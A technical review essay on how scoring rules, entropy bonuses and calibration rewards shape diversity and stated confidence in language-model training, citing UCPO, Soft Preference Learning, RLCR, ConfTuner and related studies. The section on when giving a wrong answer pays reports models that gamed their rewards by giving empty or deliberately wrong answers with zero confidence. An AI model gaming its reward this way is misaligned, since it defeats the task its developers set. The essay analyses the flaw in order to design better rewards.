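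All these scores are kernel scores, which use similarity where the formulas above use distance. A kernel score rewards similarity to the outcome and subtracts half the average similarity between two samples. It is proper when the similarity function, or kernel, is positive definite, meaning that Σ aᵢaⱼkᵢⱼ is never negative for any real numbers a₁, a₂, and so on. If identical answers have a similarity of 1 and all others 0, the result is half the Brier score plus a constant, so the agreement penalty is the simplest member of the family. Waghmare and Ziegel also point out that under a kernel score, reporting q when the truth is p loses as much expected score as reporting p when the truth is q. KL divergence does not have this symmetry.

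### Energy scores in language models

The log score requires a probability for the outcome, and some models can't calculate one. *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* describes a model that predicts a vector that represents a chunk of several tokens. This reduces the number of steps, but there are infinitely many possible vectors, so the model can't list a probability for each one. It is trained instead with the energy score, which needs only samples. The model draws several candidate vectors, and the loss compares their distances from the actual vector with their distances from each other.

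The paper writes the score as the average distance between two samples minus twice the average distance to the outcome, which keeps the required one-to-two ratio between the terms' weights. Without the first term, the model would do best by always predicting one central vector, which might decode to text that matches none of the likely continuations. With chunks of four tokens, the trained model performed about as well as strong ordinary models with much less computation.

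This works only if nearby vectors represent the same text. An encoder trained only to reconstruct tokens packed the vectors so tightly that a small error in one could produce an unrelated sequence, so the researchers added noise during training. The final encoder represents four tokens with 128 numbers and still recovers more than 99.9% of tokens after random shifts with a standard deviation of about 0.3 in each number.

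Every strictly proper score is optimized by the true distribution, but different scores penalize errors differently. Waghmare and Ziegel note that two proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data. The energy score penalizes near misses in the vector space less than distant ones, while the log score ignores closeness. An imperfectly trained model's remaining errors therefore depend partly on how its developers chose to measure distance.

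### Spreading probability evenly over correct answers

If a question has several correct solutions, neither accuracy nor pass@k distinguishes between a model that knows one of them and a model that uses them all. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, add a term that does. Write Z for the model's total probability of a correct response, q⁺ for its distribution among the correct responses and u for the even distribution over them. Their method, UCPO, maximises

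ln Z − τ·KL(u‖q⁺).

Both terms are at most zero. The first is zero only when every response is correct, and the second is zero only when all correct responses are equally likely. A uniform distribution over the correct responses is therefore the unique optimum for any τ above zero.

In practice, UCPO keeps the total weight that group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) gives to the correct samples but redistributes it among them. It divides a proportion 1 − τ equally and the rest in inverse proportion to the samples' probabilities. If there are two correct samples and one is nine times as likely as the other, then at τ = 0.2, the value used in the experiments, the likelier one gets 42% of the weight and the other gets 58%. GRPO would give each 50%.

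The formula applies to complete responses, whose probabilities differ enormously. If the tokens in one 1,000-token solution are on average 1% more likely than those in another, the first solution is about 21,000 times as likely as the second, and the second receives nearly all of the redistributed weight. Spreading probability evenly over texts would also favour solution methods that can be worded in more ways.

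Lochab and colleagues first tested the idea on a toy model with 20 possible outputs, three of them correct. GRPO concentrated probability on a single correct output in all five runs, even when the three began with equal probability. It settled on the first output in three runs and on each of the others in one, which fits the explanation that chance differences between samples start the collapse. UCPO kept the probabilities of the three correct outputs close to equal. An entropy bonus over all 20 outputs also evened them out, but it gave probability to the wrong outputs too, and a larger bonus gave them more.

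They then trained three language models on 10,000 competition problems. The table gives averages over five mathematics benchmarks, with pass@1 first and pass@64 second.

| Model | GRPO | Pass@k training | UCPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 41.8 / 74.8 | 35.1 / 77.9 | 39.7 / 78.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 47.4 / 79.7 | 42.7 / 79.9 | 47.6 / 83.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.1 / 68.4 | 28.8 / 71.1 | 33.9 / 73.2 |

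UCPO raised pass@64 by 3.5 to 4.8 points and lowered pass@1 by at most two points, while pass@k training lowered pass@1 by about five or more. The largest gain on a single benchmark, 13 points for Qwen2.5-7B on AIME 2024, amounts to only four more problems out of 30. On the second model, a method that adds an entropy-based bonus to the updates reached 83.1, almost the same as UCPO. The share of equations unique to one correct solution rose from 0.182 to 0.215 on average. That increase may not mean the models used more approaches, because rewarding varied equations did not have that effect in Lee and colleagues' experiments.

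Lochab and colleagues justify the even spread partly by robustness. If an unforeseen change rules out a few correct solutions, an even spread keeps the most probability on the remaining ones in the worst case. They also present the even spread as the exact optimum of an accuracy reward with a small entropy bonus. That holds only in the limit as the bonus shrinks to zero, because any positive bonus leaves some probability on wrong answers.

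Neither argument concerns how likely anything is. Suppose mathematicians prove a theorem by one method 95% of the time and by another 5% of the time. A model that uses each method half the time has not been asked to report those frequencies and is not reporting them. Both proofs are valid, so the even split doesn't mislead anyone about the theorem. The split is a decision about how the model should behave, like a teacher's decision to show both proofs.

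The even split becomes misleading when an answer can be acceptable without being true. Suppose a patient's symptoms point to three diagnoses with chances of 60%, 30% and 10%, and a grader accepts all three as reasonable. The even-spread policy gives each diagnosis a third of the time. A doctor who treated those frequencies as probabilities would think the least likely diagnosis was more than three times as likely as it is.

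For questions with one correct answer, UCPO's objective and its implementation lead to different results. On the bridge questions, the evenness term vanishes and leaves MaxRL's objective, whose optimum is honest. But the implementation starts from GRPO's weights and leaves them unchanged when all the correct samples are identical, so the more likely year ends up with all the probability, as it does with GRPO. The experiments did not measure calibration.

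### How other rewards balance quality and difference

Methods for training on checkable answers treat the probabilities of correct solutions differently. Under GRPO, these probabilities depend on chance and on which solutions the model already favours. According to Lochab and colleagues, LAD preserves their proportions from before the update, and F-GRPO reduces the updates on easy questions, where they find that probability concentrates most. None of these methods determines how a model should divide its probability when it doesn't know which answer is correct.

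Some rewards for sets do divide probability correctly among answers. Shao and colleagues list a family of strictly proper power scores that includes the Brier score. The next member is 3qᵢ² − 2Σ qⱼ³, where i is the outcome that happened. It equals three times the chance that two samples both match the outcome, minus twice the chance that three samples all agree, so a trainer could estimate it from small groups of samples. A larger set therefore doesn't have to distort probabilities if the penalty for agreement has the right form and weight.

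Other sensible goals are best met by probabilities that differ from the true ones. *A Unified Framework for Problems on Guessing, Source Coding and Task Partitioning* (2019) discusses someone who guesses repeatedly without remembering earlier guesses, and who does best by drawing guesses from a distribution proportional to a power of the true one. To minimise the average number of guesses, Σ pᵢ/qᵢ, the guesser should make each guessing probability qᵢ proportional to the square root of the true probability pᵢ, which is equivalent to sampling at a temperature of 2. With the 60/30/10 probabilities, this takes 2.7 guesses on average, against 3 for honest sampling.

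The next table compares the optimum of several rewards on that example. For the distance bonuses, all three answers are equally far apart.

| Reward | 60% answer | 30% answer | 10% answer | Proper for any true probabilities? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the outcome plus half the distance between samples | 60% | 30% | 10% | Yes, if the distance meets the condition |
| Closeness to the outcome plus the full distance between samples | 47% | 32% | 22% | No |
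| Three-sample power score | 60% | 30% | 10% | Yes |
| Fewest guesses | 47% | 33% | 19% | No |
| Even spread, all three accepted | 33% | 33% | 33% | No |

Developers can also set a minimum for quality and maximise variety above it. *Quality-Constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (Pan, Hong and colleagues, 2026) maximises entropy while requiring an average reward at least as high as ordinary preference training achieves. At the optimum, each response's probability is proportional to e^(λr), where r is its reward and the required quality determines λ. An entropy bonus of strength 1/λ gives the same result. With rewards from a Bradley–Terry fit, the model matches raters' preferences only at λ = 1, and a minimum based on another model's average reward would produce that value only by coincidence.

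When training on preference pairs, Pan and colleagues set 1/λ to 0.004, so the optimum raises the raters' preferences to the power 250. If 51% of raters prefer one response to another, a model at the optimum would give the preferred response about 22,000 times as often as the other. The trained models were nevertheless more varied than those from ordinary preference training on every base model tested. They were trained for only one pass through the data at a low learning rate, so they probably stopped far short of the optimum, and their variety is weak evidence of what the objective rewards.

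## Do models trained for diversity turn out worse calibrated?

Few experiments have measured both the variety of a model's output and the accuracy of its probabilities. In the most direct one, adding an entropy term to preference training improved calibration. This is compatible with the theory, because ordinary preference training leaves models overconfident, and flattening their probabilities can make them more accurate. But the same term can also flatten probabilities that were already accurate, and many of the measures researchers use don't distinguish the two cases.

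### More entropy in preference training

Slocum and colleagues tested Soft Preference Learning on a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned on conversations. They trained several versions on preferences between chat responses, keeping the weight on closeness to the reference model at β = 0.1 and varying the weight α on entropy. When α = β, the method is ordinary direct preference optimisation (DPO). They then gave each version multiple-choice questions from MMLU and from TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, and compared the probabilities it assigned to the letters A to D with the correct answers.

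On both tests, the DPO version was significantly less well calibrated than the model it started from. Raising α improved the expected calibration error (ECE) and the Brier score, which soon became better than the starting model's, while accuracy stayed close to DPO's. Versions with α slightly above β were both more accurate and better calibrated than DPO.

A simple explanation for this result is that the entropy term reversed some of the sharpening that DPO had caused. When the answer is a single letter, Soft Preference Learning would ideally produce the DPO model's distribution at a temperature of α/β. A developer could therefore, in theory, get the same improvement by changing the temperature after training. Luo and colleagues similarly adjusted the temperature of a DPO-trained Llama model. The preference matching theorem doesn't explain the result, because it concerns raters' preferences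 between responses, not the answers to exam questions.

In longer text, the method has a clearer advantage over raising the temperature. In chat experiments with α/β between 1 and 11, it gave a better trade-off between quality and diversity than DPO with a raised temperature on all nine pairs of measures. Quality still declined at high values of α, and on mathematics it declined almost as soon as α increased. The table shows the percentage of GSM8K school problems solved in one attempt and in at least one of 128 attempts. Slocum and colleagues classified the problems by how many attempts another Mistral model needed to solve them.

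| Problems | DPO | α/β = 1.1 | α/β = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 34.2 / 98.8 | 24.3 / 98.4 | 21.9 / 98.2 |
| Medium | 9.0 / 85.3 | 5.8 / 81.1 | 5.2 / 74.4 |
| Hard | 1.4 / 48.8 | 1.2 / 58.3 | 0.9 / 43.1 |

Setting the entropy weight only 10% above DPO's lowered single-attempt accuracy on easy problems by ten percentage points. A multiple-choice test can miss such a loss because flattening the probabilities of the four answer letters doesn't change which one is most likely, whereas a sampled solution can go wrong at any of its many steps.

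### Telling honest probabilities from flat ones

Suppose a model answers equal numbers of easy and hard questions, and gets 90% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones right. Its overall accuracy is 70%. The next table compares five ways it could report its confidence. The Brier loss is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better.

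| Report | Easy | Hard | Average confidence | ECE | Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 99% | 85% | 92% | 0.22 | 0.235 |
| Honest | 90% | 50% | 70% | 0 | 0.170 |
| Constant | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.210 |
| Reversed | 50% | 90% | 70% | 0.40 | 0.330 |
| Too flat | 55% | 52% | 53.5% | 0.19 | 0.231 |

Average confidence is 70% in three of the five cases, including the one where the model is most confident when it is least accurate. The ECE detects the problem in that case, but it gives a perfect score to the constant report, just as it does to the forecaster who says "30%" every morning. Only the Brier loss, a proper score, is lowest for the honest report.

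A better Brier loss doesn't prove that the new probabilities are honest. The constant report and even the one that is too flat have a lower loss than the overconfident one. An improvement shows only that the new probabilities are closer to the truth on average, and if the answers have changed too, part of the improvement can come from greater accuracy.

A stricter test is to fit a separate temperature to each model on one set of questions, then compare their log scores on another. If the model trained for diversity still does better, its training has improved something that one temperature can't correct, such as how well its probabilities separate answers likely to be right from those likely to be wrong. If the difference disappears, the diversity term did no more for calibration than a temperature would have. According to the formula for Soft Preference Learning, the difference would disappear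 on single-letter answers if training reached the optimum. The improvement in Brier score at similar accuracy does show that the extra entropy did not flatten the letters' probabilities enough to make them worse than DPO's.

### Changing the penalty instead

Another way to preserve variety is to replace the KL penalty with a different measure of distance from the reference model. In *Beyond Reverse KL*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) derived versions of DPO for a family of such measures, called f-divergences. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on preferences between chat responses. With the standard penalty, KL(q‖π), the model's preferences matched the raters' in 67.2% of comparisons. With the reversed penalty, KL(π‖q), agreement fell to 54.3%, but the proportion of distinct two-word sequences in its responses rose from 0.151 to 0.210. Other penalties gave results between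 these two.

Calibration was measured by how well the model's probabilities predicted which of two responses a rater had chosen. Expected calibration error (ECE) rose during training, and a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model limited the rise. This supports keeping the model close to a well-calibrated starting point, but it doesn't show that variety protects calibration. The most varied model agreed with raters only slightly more often than chance, so it may have stayed varied largely because it had learned so little from the preferences.

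Wang and colleagues also prove a limit on how much training can raise the ECE, which depends on the divergence between the old and new models. For KL divergence, the limit is the average of 2√(2·KL) over prompts. A divergence of 0.01 allows the ECE to rise by up to 0.28, and a divergence of 0.125 allows a rise of up to 1, the largest possible. The divergence between two models' distributions over whole responses can easily be larger than 0.125, so the theorem guarantees little for long text.

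The benefits of Soft Preference Learning may also depend on the model. When Pan and colleagues used it as a baseline on four Qwen and Llama models, it usually increased diversity compared with standard preference training. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, however, it produced the least diverse responses of any method they tested. On that model and a smaller Llama, it also reduced response quality below its level before training. They did not measure calibration, so it remains open whether the calibration gains on Mistral extend to these models.

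### Entropy bonuses in reinforcement learning

For reinforcement learning on checkable answers, the closest evidence comes from *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*. The paper reports training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model using group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) with entropy bonuses of −0.001, 0, 0.001 and 0.002, and compares the average log-probability per token of correct and incorrect responses. Before training, correct responses generally had higher probabilities than incorrect ones. GRPO without an entropy bonus raised both and narrowed the gap. The negative bonus strengthened both effects, while the positive bonuses weakened them, and the larger one weakened them more.

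The study describes this as less overconfidence and better calibration, but its measure can't establish either. When a model samples at temperature 1, the average of −ln q over its own tokens estimates its entropy per token. A bonus that raises entropy therefore lowers the average log-probability almost by definition, whether or not the probabilities become more accurate. The gap between correct and incorrect responses is more informative, but flattening can affect that too, because the gap must be small when nearly all the log-probabilities are close to zero. An ECE or a proper score for the final answers would have settled the question.

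Other studies support the claim that ordinary training makes models overconfident in wrong answers. *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) found that a model's confidence in its wrong answers varied widely before GRPO, and that training concentrated probability on correct and incorrect outputs alike. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) suggests that this happens because a model that concentrates its answers on the problems it has solved also becomes less varied on the ones it hasn't. In the paper's experiments, reinforcement learning reduced diversity more on unsolved problems than on average. Losing diversity on unsolved problems harms calibration more, because probability collects on wrong answers.

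A model can keep its entropy high without losing accuracy on the task it trains on. In *Revisiting Entropy*, a model trained with an adaptive entropy bonus had about 17 times the entropy of one trained with ordinary GRPO. Its average accuracy on five mathematics tests was 45.4%, against 45.0% without the bonus, but on two tests of programming and following instructions it was 18.0%, against 21.1%. *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026) often observed bonuses strong enough to make the text incoherent. Such a bonus makes a model less confident without making its probabilities more honest.

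Miscalibration in these experiments can also come from a part of the algorithm unrelated to diversity. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to predict whether switching off a gene would have a strong effect on a cell. The reward was the log score of the model's stated probability, so honest reporting should have been optimal. With GRPO, the ECE was 0.292. When they stopped dividing rewards by their standard deviation within each group of samples, the ECE fell to 0.036, while accuracy barely changed (67% and 68%).

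A short calculation shows why the division matters so much. Suppose the probabilities that the model writes for a question cluster around c, with a small spread s. If the event happens, the log score rises with the reported probability at a rate of 1/c, and the scores in the group have a spread of about s/c. Dividing the first by the second gives 1/s. If the event doesn't happen, the same division gives −1/s. For an event with probability p, the average incentive to report a higher number is therefore

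p/s − (1 − p)/s = (2p − 1)/s,

which doesn't depend on c. Whenever p is above one-half, the model gains by raising its report, however high it already is. The division has turned the log score into a linear score. In a simulation with known probabilities, Bereket and Leskovec saw exactly this: GRPO drove every report to the lowest or highest number available, 1% or 99%.

Many methods for preserving diversity also change how GRPO weights its samples. If one of them also drops the division by the standard deviation and produces a better calibrated model than ordinary GRPO, the improvement could come from dropping the division rather than from the diversity term.

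A diversity reward can also apply to confidence numbers. In *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning*, Rodriguez and Rohrbach (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to write its confidence in its answers to mathematics problems. To spread these numbers across the whole range from 0 to 1, they also rewarded the model for using numbers that were rare among its other responses. The model trained with the full method could answer 42.4% of test questions while keeping errors to 5% of those answers. Without the diversity reward, this fell to 20.1%, because the model could no longer separate the answers most likely to be correct from those that were merely good. On questions outside mathematics, removing the reward slightly improved the overall trade-off between the share of questions answered and the error rate.

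Spreading confidence evenly between 0% and 100% does not by itself make a model's reports honest. If a model that was right 73% of the time did this, its stated confidence would average 50%. The variety helps only because other rewards train the model to give correct answers higher confidence.

Making a model's answers more varied can also leave its stated confidence largely unchanged. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* varied the sampling temperature, and the Brier loss of the stated probabilities stayed between 0.19 and 0.21.

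### Training models to be random on request

Baldelli and colleagues trained models to draw random numbers and increased variety without a diversity bonus. Their objective is a log score whose target is the distribution named in the prompt, so it is strictly proper, and the best-scoring model is exactly as varied as that distribution.

Soft-target fine-tuning, one of the two versions compared, gives the model the correct probability of each possible next token. For a random whole number from 1 to 20, for example, the first digit should be 1 in 55% of cases (1 itself and 10 to 19), and the number should end after that digit in one of every eleven of those cases. Hard-target fine-tuning, the other version, shows the model numbers drawn from the distribution. Both have the same optimum, but a single draw carries less information than the full set of probabilities, so the hard-target version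 used about ten times as many updates.

The training carried over to requests in ordinary language, such as naming a random city. On 102 such requests, soft-target training raised the proportion of different answers among 100 Qwen3-14B samples from 11% to 49%. Another test, NoveltyBench, groups ten responses by meaning and gives credit for quality only to the first in each group. Soft-target training gave the best overall score for 8 of the 12 models. For GPT-OSS-20B, the responses became more distinct, but the score fell from 3.8 to 2.2 because their quality dropped.

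Baldelli and colleagues use "calibration" to mean that a model's outputs match a requested distribution, which they distinguish from calibrated uncertainty about facts. A model that names each day of the week one-seventh of the time when asked for a random day is calibrated in their sense. It could still be wrong about 40% of the claims it makes with near certainty. The experiments therefore show that training can give models control over randomness, but not that it makes their confidence in factual answers more accurate.

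After the training, scores on GSM8K also fell substantially, and a combined score for five tests of general ability fell for nine of the twelve models with soft targets. Each of the five tests had only 100 questions, so small changes for a single model mean little. Baldelli and colleagues suspect that practice at giving short answers without reasoning made the models less likely to work through problems. If so, the losses come from the format of the training examples rather than from training for variety.

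Perplexity on ordinary text from many sources can show whether the training simply flattened every distribution. Perplexity is based on the log score, so indiscriminate flattening of accurate probabilities would make it worse. With soft targets, perplexity stayed the same or improved for 11 of the 12 models.

This rules out harmful flattening, but flattening could still have helped. Chat training may have left the original models overconfident about ordinary text, and spreading their probabilities more evenly would then also improve perplexity. Gemma-3-12B, which started with one of the worst scores, had the largest absolute improvement, from 56.6 to 36.3. Fitting a temperature to the original models on the same kind of text would show how much of the improvement came from flattening alone.

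### What most diversity studies measure

Much of the research on diversity uses measures that provide little evidence about calibration. Two papers varied the sampling temperature during reinforcement learning. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) found that high temperatures late in training prevented collapse and supported further progress. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) recommends choosing a temperature that keeps entropy near 0.3, because this gave good results on mathematics and programming. Neither finding concerns whether the resulting probabilities are accurate. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) compares several training methods by how varied their correct solutions are.

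Rath, Dandekar and colleagues (2026), in *What pass@k Cannot Measure*, argue that pass@k, the most common measure, doesn't reliably detect diversity either. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on school mathematics with GRPO and, separately, by fine-tuning it on its own shortest correct solutions. The two methods moved three measures of diversity in opposite directions in all three runs of each, yet neither method was consistently better on pass@8 or pass@32. Pass@1 was consistently higher for the method whose correct solutions were less diverse.

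| Study | What it varied | Measures it compared |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Rewards for differences between samples | Pass@1, pass@32, number of approaches |
| *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* | Exploration based on final answers | Pass@k, number of different answers |
| *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* | Replay and other training methods | Variety of equations, wording and embeddings |
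| *Scaling Up RL* | Sampling temperature in training | Reward, accuracy |
| *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* | Sampling temperature in training | Entropy, accuracy |
| Rath and colleagues | GRPO or fine-tuning on correct solutions | Pass@k, entropy, number of different answers |
| Pan and colleagues | Entropy with a minimum quality | Judged quality, variety of wording, meaning and syntax |

Pass@k depends only on how often a model gives the correct answer, so models with the same pass@k can differ greatly in confidence. Suppose two models each answer a question correctly 30% of the time. The first gives the same wrong answer the remaining 70% of the time, while the second gives seven different wrong answers, each 10% of the time. They have the same pass@k for every k. But the first model's most common answer is wrong, with 70% confidence, while the second's is correct, with 30% confidence.

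A full set of pass@k results is more informative than any one of them. When each question has one correct answer, the series behind MaxRL can be used to calculate the average log score of the answer distribution from pass@k at every k. If one model has higher pass@k than another at every k, it therefore has a better log score, even if nobody measured its calibration.

This gives another way to read the GSM8K results from Slocum and colleagues. On easy and medium problems, DPO did better than both versions with extra entropy at all five sample sizes they reported, from 1 to 128. On hard problems, the version with α/β = 1.1 was ahead at 64 and 128 samples. The extra entropy probably lowered the log score on problems the model could often solve, and may have raised it on those it rarely could. Problems still unsolved after 128 samples could change either total, because the log score penalises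 very small probabilities heavily. The multiple-choice tests, on which extra entropy improved calibration, may therefore be a poor guide to its effect on answers that take many steps to work out.

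## Can a model vary its answers and still state its confidence truthfully?

Most of the methods so far use the same probabilities to choose answers and to show how uncertain the model is. A developer can separate the two by having the model write an answer and then the probability that it is correct. If a strictly proper scoring rule applies to that stated probability, the answers can vary without making it misleading to readers.

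### Scoring the answer and the confidence together

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their version of this design reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model reasons, gives an answer, analyses what might be wrong with it and states a confidence c between 0 and 1. If z is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

z − (c − z)².

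The first term rewards accuracy, and the second is a Brier penalty on the confidence. For an answer with a chance p of being correct, the expected reward is

p − p(1 − c)² − (1 − p)c² = p² − (c − p)².

The best confidence is therefore c = p, and an answer with truthful confidence earns p². On the bridge questions, the more likely year earns 0.49 with a stated confidence of 70%, and the other year earns 0.09 with 30%. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero earns nothing, so the model can't gain by choosing an answer just because it is predictably wrong.

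The correctness term is essential. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on the Brier penalty alone, it learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, which made it perfectly calibrated even though none of its answers were correct.

### When it pays to give a wrong answer

Replacing the Brier penalty with the log score brings some of this problem back. An answer with probability p of being right, stated with confidence p, then earns p − h(p) on average, where h(p) is the entropy of whether the answer is right. At p = 0.6 this is 0.60 − 0.67 = −0.07, while an answer that is certainly wrong, stated with zero confidence, still earns 0. When the model's chance of being right is below about 65%, it therefore earns more by giving a wrong answer with zero confidence.

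Damani and colleagues prove a general condition for avoiding this. At every stated confidence c, the penalty for a correct answer must not exceed the penalty for a wrong one by more than the reward for being correct. With the Brier penalty, the excess is (1 − c)² − c² = 1 − 2c, which is never more than 1, so a reward of 1 is enough. With the log score, the excess is ln((1 − c)/c), which grows without limit as c approaches zero, so no fixed reward is large enough.

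One test of this was a guessing game in which a model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next. It could also answer "−1", which was always wrong. The model trained with the log score chose "−1" with zero confidence almost every time. The model trained with the Brier penalty was right 34.4% of the time, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.02. But on a realistic set of questions, the log score did not cause this collapse, and accuracy was only 2.6 points lower than with the Brier penalty.

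Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, did find the problem on realistic questions. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on a version of HotpotQA with some paragraphs removed. Questions in HotpotQA require combining facts from several paragraphs. The table shows the model's accuracy and the chance of success below which each reward favours a deliberately wrong answer.

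| Reward | Favours giving up below | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | never | 63% | 43% | 21% |
| Correctness and Brier penalty | never | 63% | 42% | 20% |
| Correctness and doubled Brier penalty | 50% | 53% | 23% | 10% |
| Correctness and log score | 65% | 20% | 6% | 2% |
| Correctness and log score × 0.19 | 1% | 63% | 42% | 21% |

Accuracy fell most under the reward with the highest threshold, and the relative losses were largest on hard questions, as the theory predicts. The doubled Brier penalty shows that a bounded score can also fail if its weight is too high. The last row shows that a log score with a small enough weight is nearly harmless. Limiting stated confidence to between 0.5% and 99.5% would remove the remaining incentive to give up.

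### What RLCR achieved

Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, two-thirds of which lacked one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer them. A second run used 15,000 mathematics problems. They did not divide rewards by their standard deviation, a step that had driven confidence to extremes in Bereket and Leskovec's experiments.

| Training | Accuracy, similar tasks | ECE, similar tasks | Accuracy, other tasks | ECE, other tasks |
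|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA, RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Mathematics, correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| Mathematics, RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

The ECE of 0.03 makes the improvement on HotpotQA look larger than it was. A model that was right 62.1% of the time and always stated 62.1% confidence would have an ECE of zero and a Brier loss of 0.235. RLCR's Brier loss was 0.21, so its confidence was only moderately more informative than a constant value.

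Most of the improvement came from the reward. Prompting the ordinary model to analyse its own uncertainty lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34, and the RLCR model still had an ECE of 0.09 when prompted to skip the analysis.

These experiments don't test whether a model can also vary its answers. The RLCR reward has no diversity term, and Damani and colleagues measured accuracy and calibration at temperature 0, where a model always picks the most likely next token. Since p² is highest for the answer most likely to be correct, RLCR on its own should concentrate a model's answers just as an accuracy reward does.

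### Adding an entropy bonus

Suppose a developer adds an entropy bonus of strength τ over the answers. If the model gives answer i with probability qᵢ and confidence cᵢ, it maximises

Σ qᵢ[pᵢ² − (cᵢ − pᵢ)²] + τH(q).

Each confidence cᵢ appears only in its own squared error, so the best cᵢ is pᵢ however strong the bonus is. The best qᵢ is then proportional to exp(pᵢ²/τ). The table shows how often the model gives each of three answers.

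| True chance | Stated confidence | No bonus | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.3 | τ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 100% | 91% | 58% | 48% |
| 30% | 30% | 0% | 6% | 24% | 28% |
| 10% | 10% | 0% | 3% | 18% | 24% |

The bonus makes sampled answers less accurate, with only 44% correct at τ = 0.3. But a user who gets the 10% answer also sees its stated confidence of 10%. Stating confidence also reduces the harm from counting wordings instead of meanings. If the 10% answer can be worded in many ways, a bonus over texts makes it appear too often, but its stated confidence should still be 10%.

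Varying its answers can help a model learn to state its confidence truthfully, because a model that never gives an answer it considers 10% likely gets no feedback on how confident it should be in that answer.

Training software normally applies an entropy bonus to every token, including the digits of the confidence. For an answer with a chance p of being correct, the best policy is then to draw c at random with a density proportional to

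exp(−(c − p)²/τ).

The stated confidence follows a bell curve centred on p with a variance of τ/2, cut off at 0 and 1. At τ = 0.01 its standard deviation is about 7 percentage points, and the cut-off lowers the average stated confidence to 94% for an answer that is certain to be right. At τ = 0.3, which gave useful variety in the table, an answer with a 90% chance of being right gets an average stated confidence of only about 67%. The bonus should therefore not apply to the confidence tokens. Excluding them matters less with the weak bonuses that many developers use, since at τ = 0.001 the standard deviation is about 2 points.

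Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, prove that a truthful number needs no entropy. Their method fine-tunes a model with a loss on its confidence number. If the model writes k% with probability qₖ, the loss is

Σ qₖ(z − k/100)²,

summed over the whole numbers from 0 to 100. The loss is linear in these probabilities, so its optimum puts all the probability on the number nearest p. Unlike the concentration of sampled answers, this loses no information, because the number itself carries the probability.

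ConfTuner needed only 2,000 training examples, with one response to each. Averaged over five question sets, it lowered ECE from 0.28 to 0.11 for a Llama model, from 0.44 to 0.19 for a Ministral model and from 0.38 to 0.29 for a Qwen model. The Qwen model's ECE was still 0.42 on HotpotQA, the dataset used for training, so a loss with the right optimum doesn't guarantee that training reaches it.

### Too little variety in the confidence

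A model can also start with too little variety in its confidence numbers to learn better ones. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled three open models before reinforcement learning and found that fewer than 5% of responses stated a confidence below 50%. They prove that the training signal for each number is proportional to the probability of sampling it, so a model that almost always writes 95% learns very slowly that 40% would have been better.

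Throughout RLCR training, the entropy of Qwen3-8B's confidence tokens stayed low. ECE fell, but the model's confidence became no better at separating correct answers from wrong ones. Low entropy may not be the only cause of this, because the training algorithm, as described, divides by the standard deviation, a step that Damani and colleagues removed.

CalibSFT, the proposed remedy, is a round of fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. It samples 50 responses to each question and scores each response 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. Each response's target confidence is halfway between its own score and the share of responses that were correct. If a model gets a question right 60% of the time, its correct responses get a target of 80% and its wrong ones 30%, so the average across all responses is 60%. Training then uses equal numbers of examples for each target, so the model already uses the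 full range of confidence levels when reinforcement learning begins.

The next table shows Qwen3-8B's results on mathematics and on other kinds of questions, with ECE before and after adding CalibSFT. ReDoubt first trains for correctness, then trains only the confidence. DCPO gives the reasoning and the confidence separate rewards.

| Method | Accuracy, mathematics | ECE, mathematics | ECE, other questions |
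|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 64.2% | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| RLCR | 65.3% | 0.14 → 0.09 | 0.31 → 0.18 |
| ReDoubt | 65.6% | 0.17 → 0.14 | 0.24 → 0.19 |
| DCPO | 64.7% | 0.12 → 0.10 | 0.32 → 0.17 |

CalibSFT helped every method and changed which one did best. An entropy bonus on the confidence tokens might serve the same purpose early in training, if the developer removed it before the end.

### Does truthful confidence cost accuracy?

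In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue that improving accuracy conflicts with improving calibration when a model is overconfident. Correct responses tend to come with higher confidence, so training that makes them more common also raises average confidence, which is already too high. Their method, DCPO, therefore applies the correctness reward only to the reasoning and answer tokens, and the calibration reward only to the confidence tokens. In their tests on five sets of mathematics problems, DCPO matched the accuracy of ordinary group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) and beat RLCR by 4.3%. It also lowered ECE from 0.435 to 0.128.

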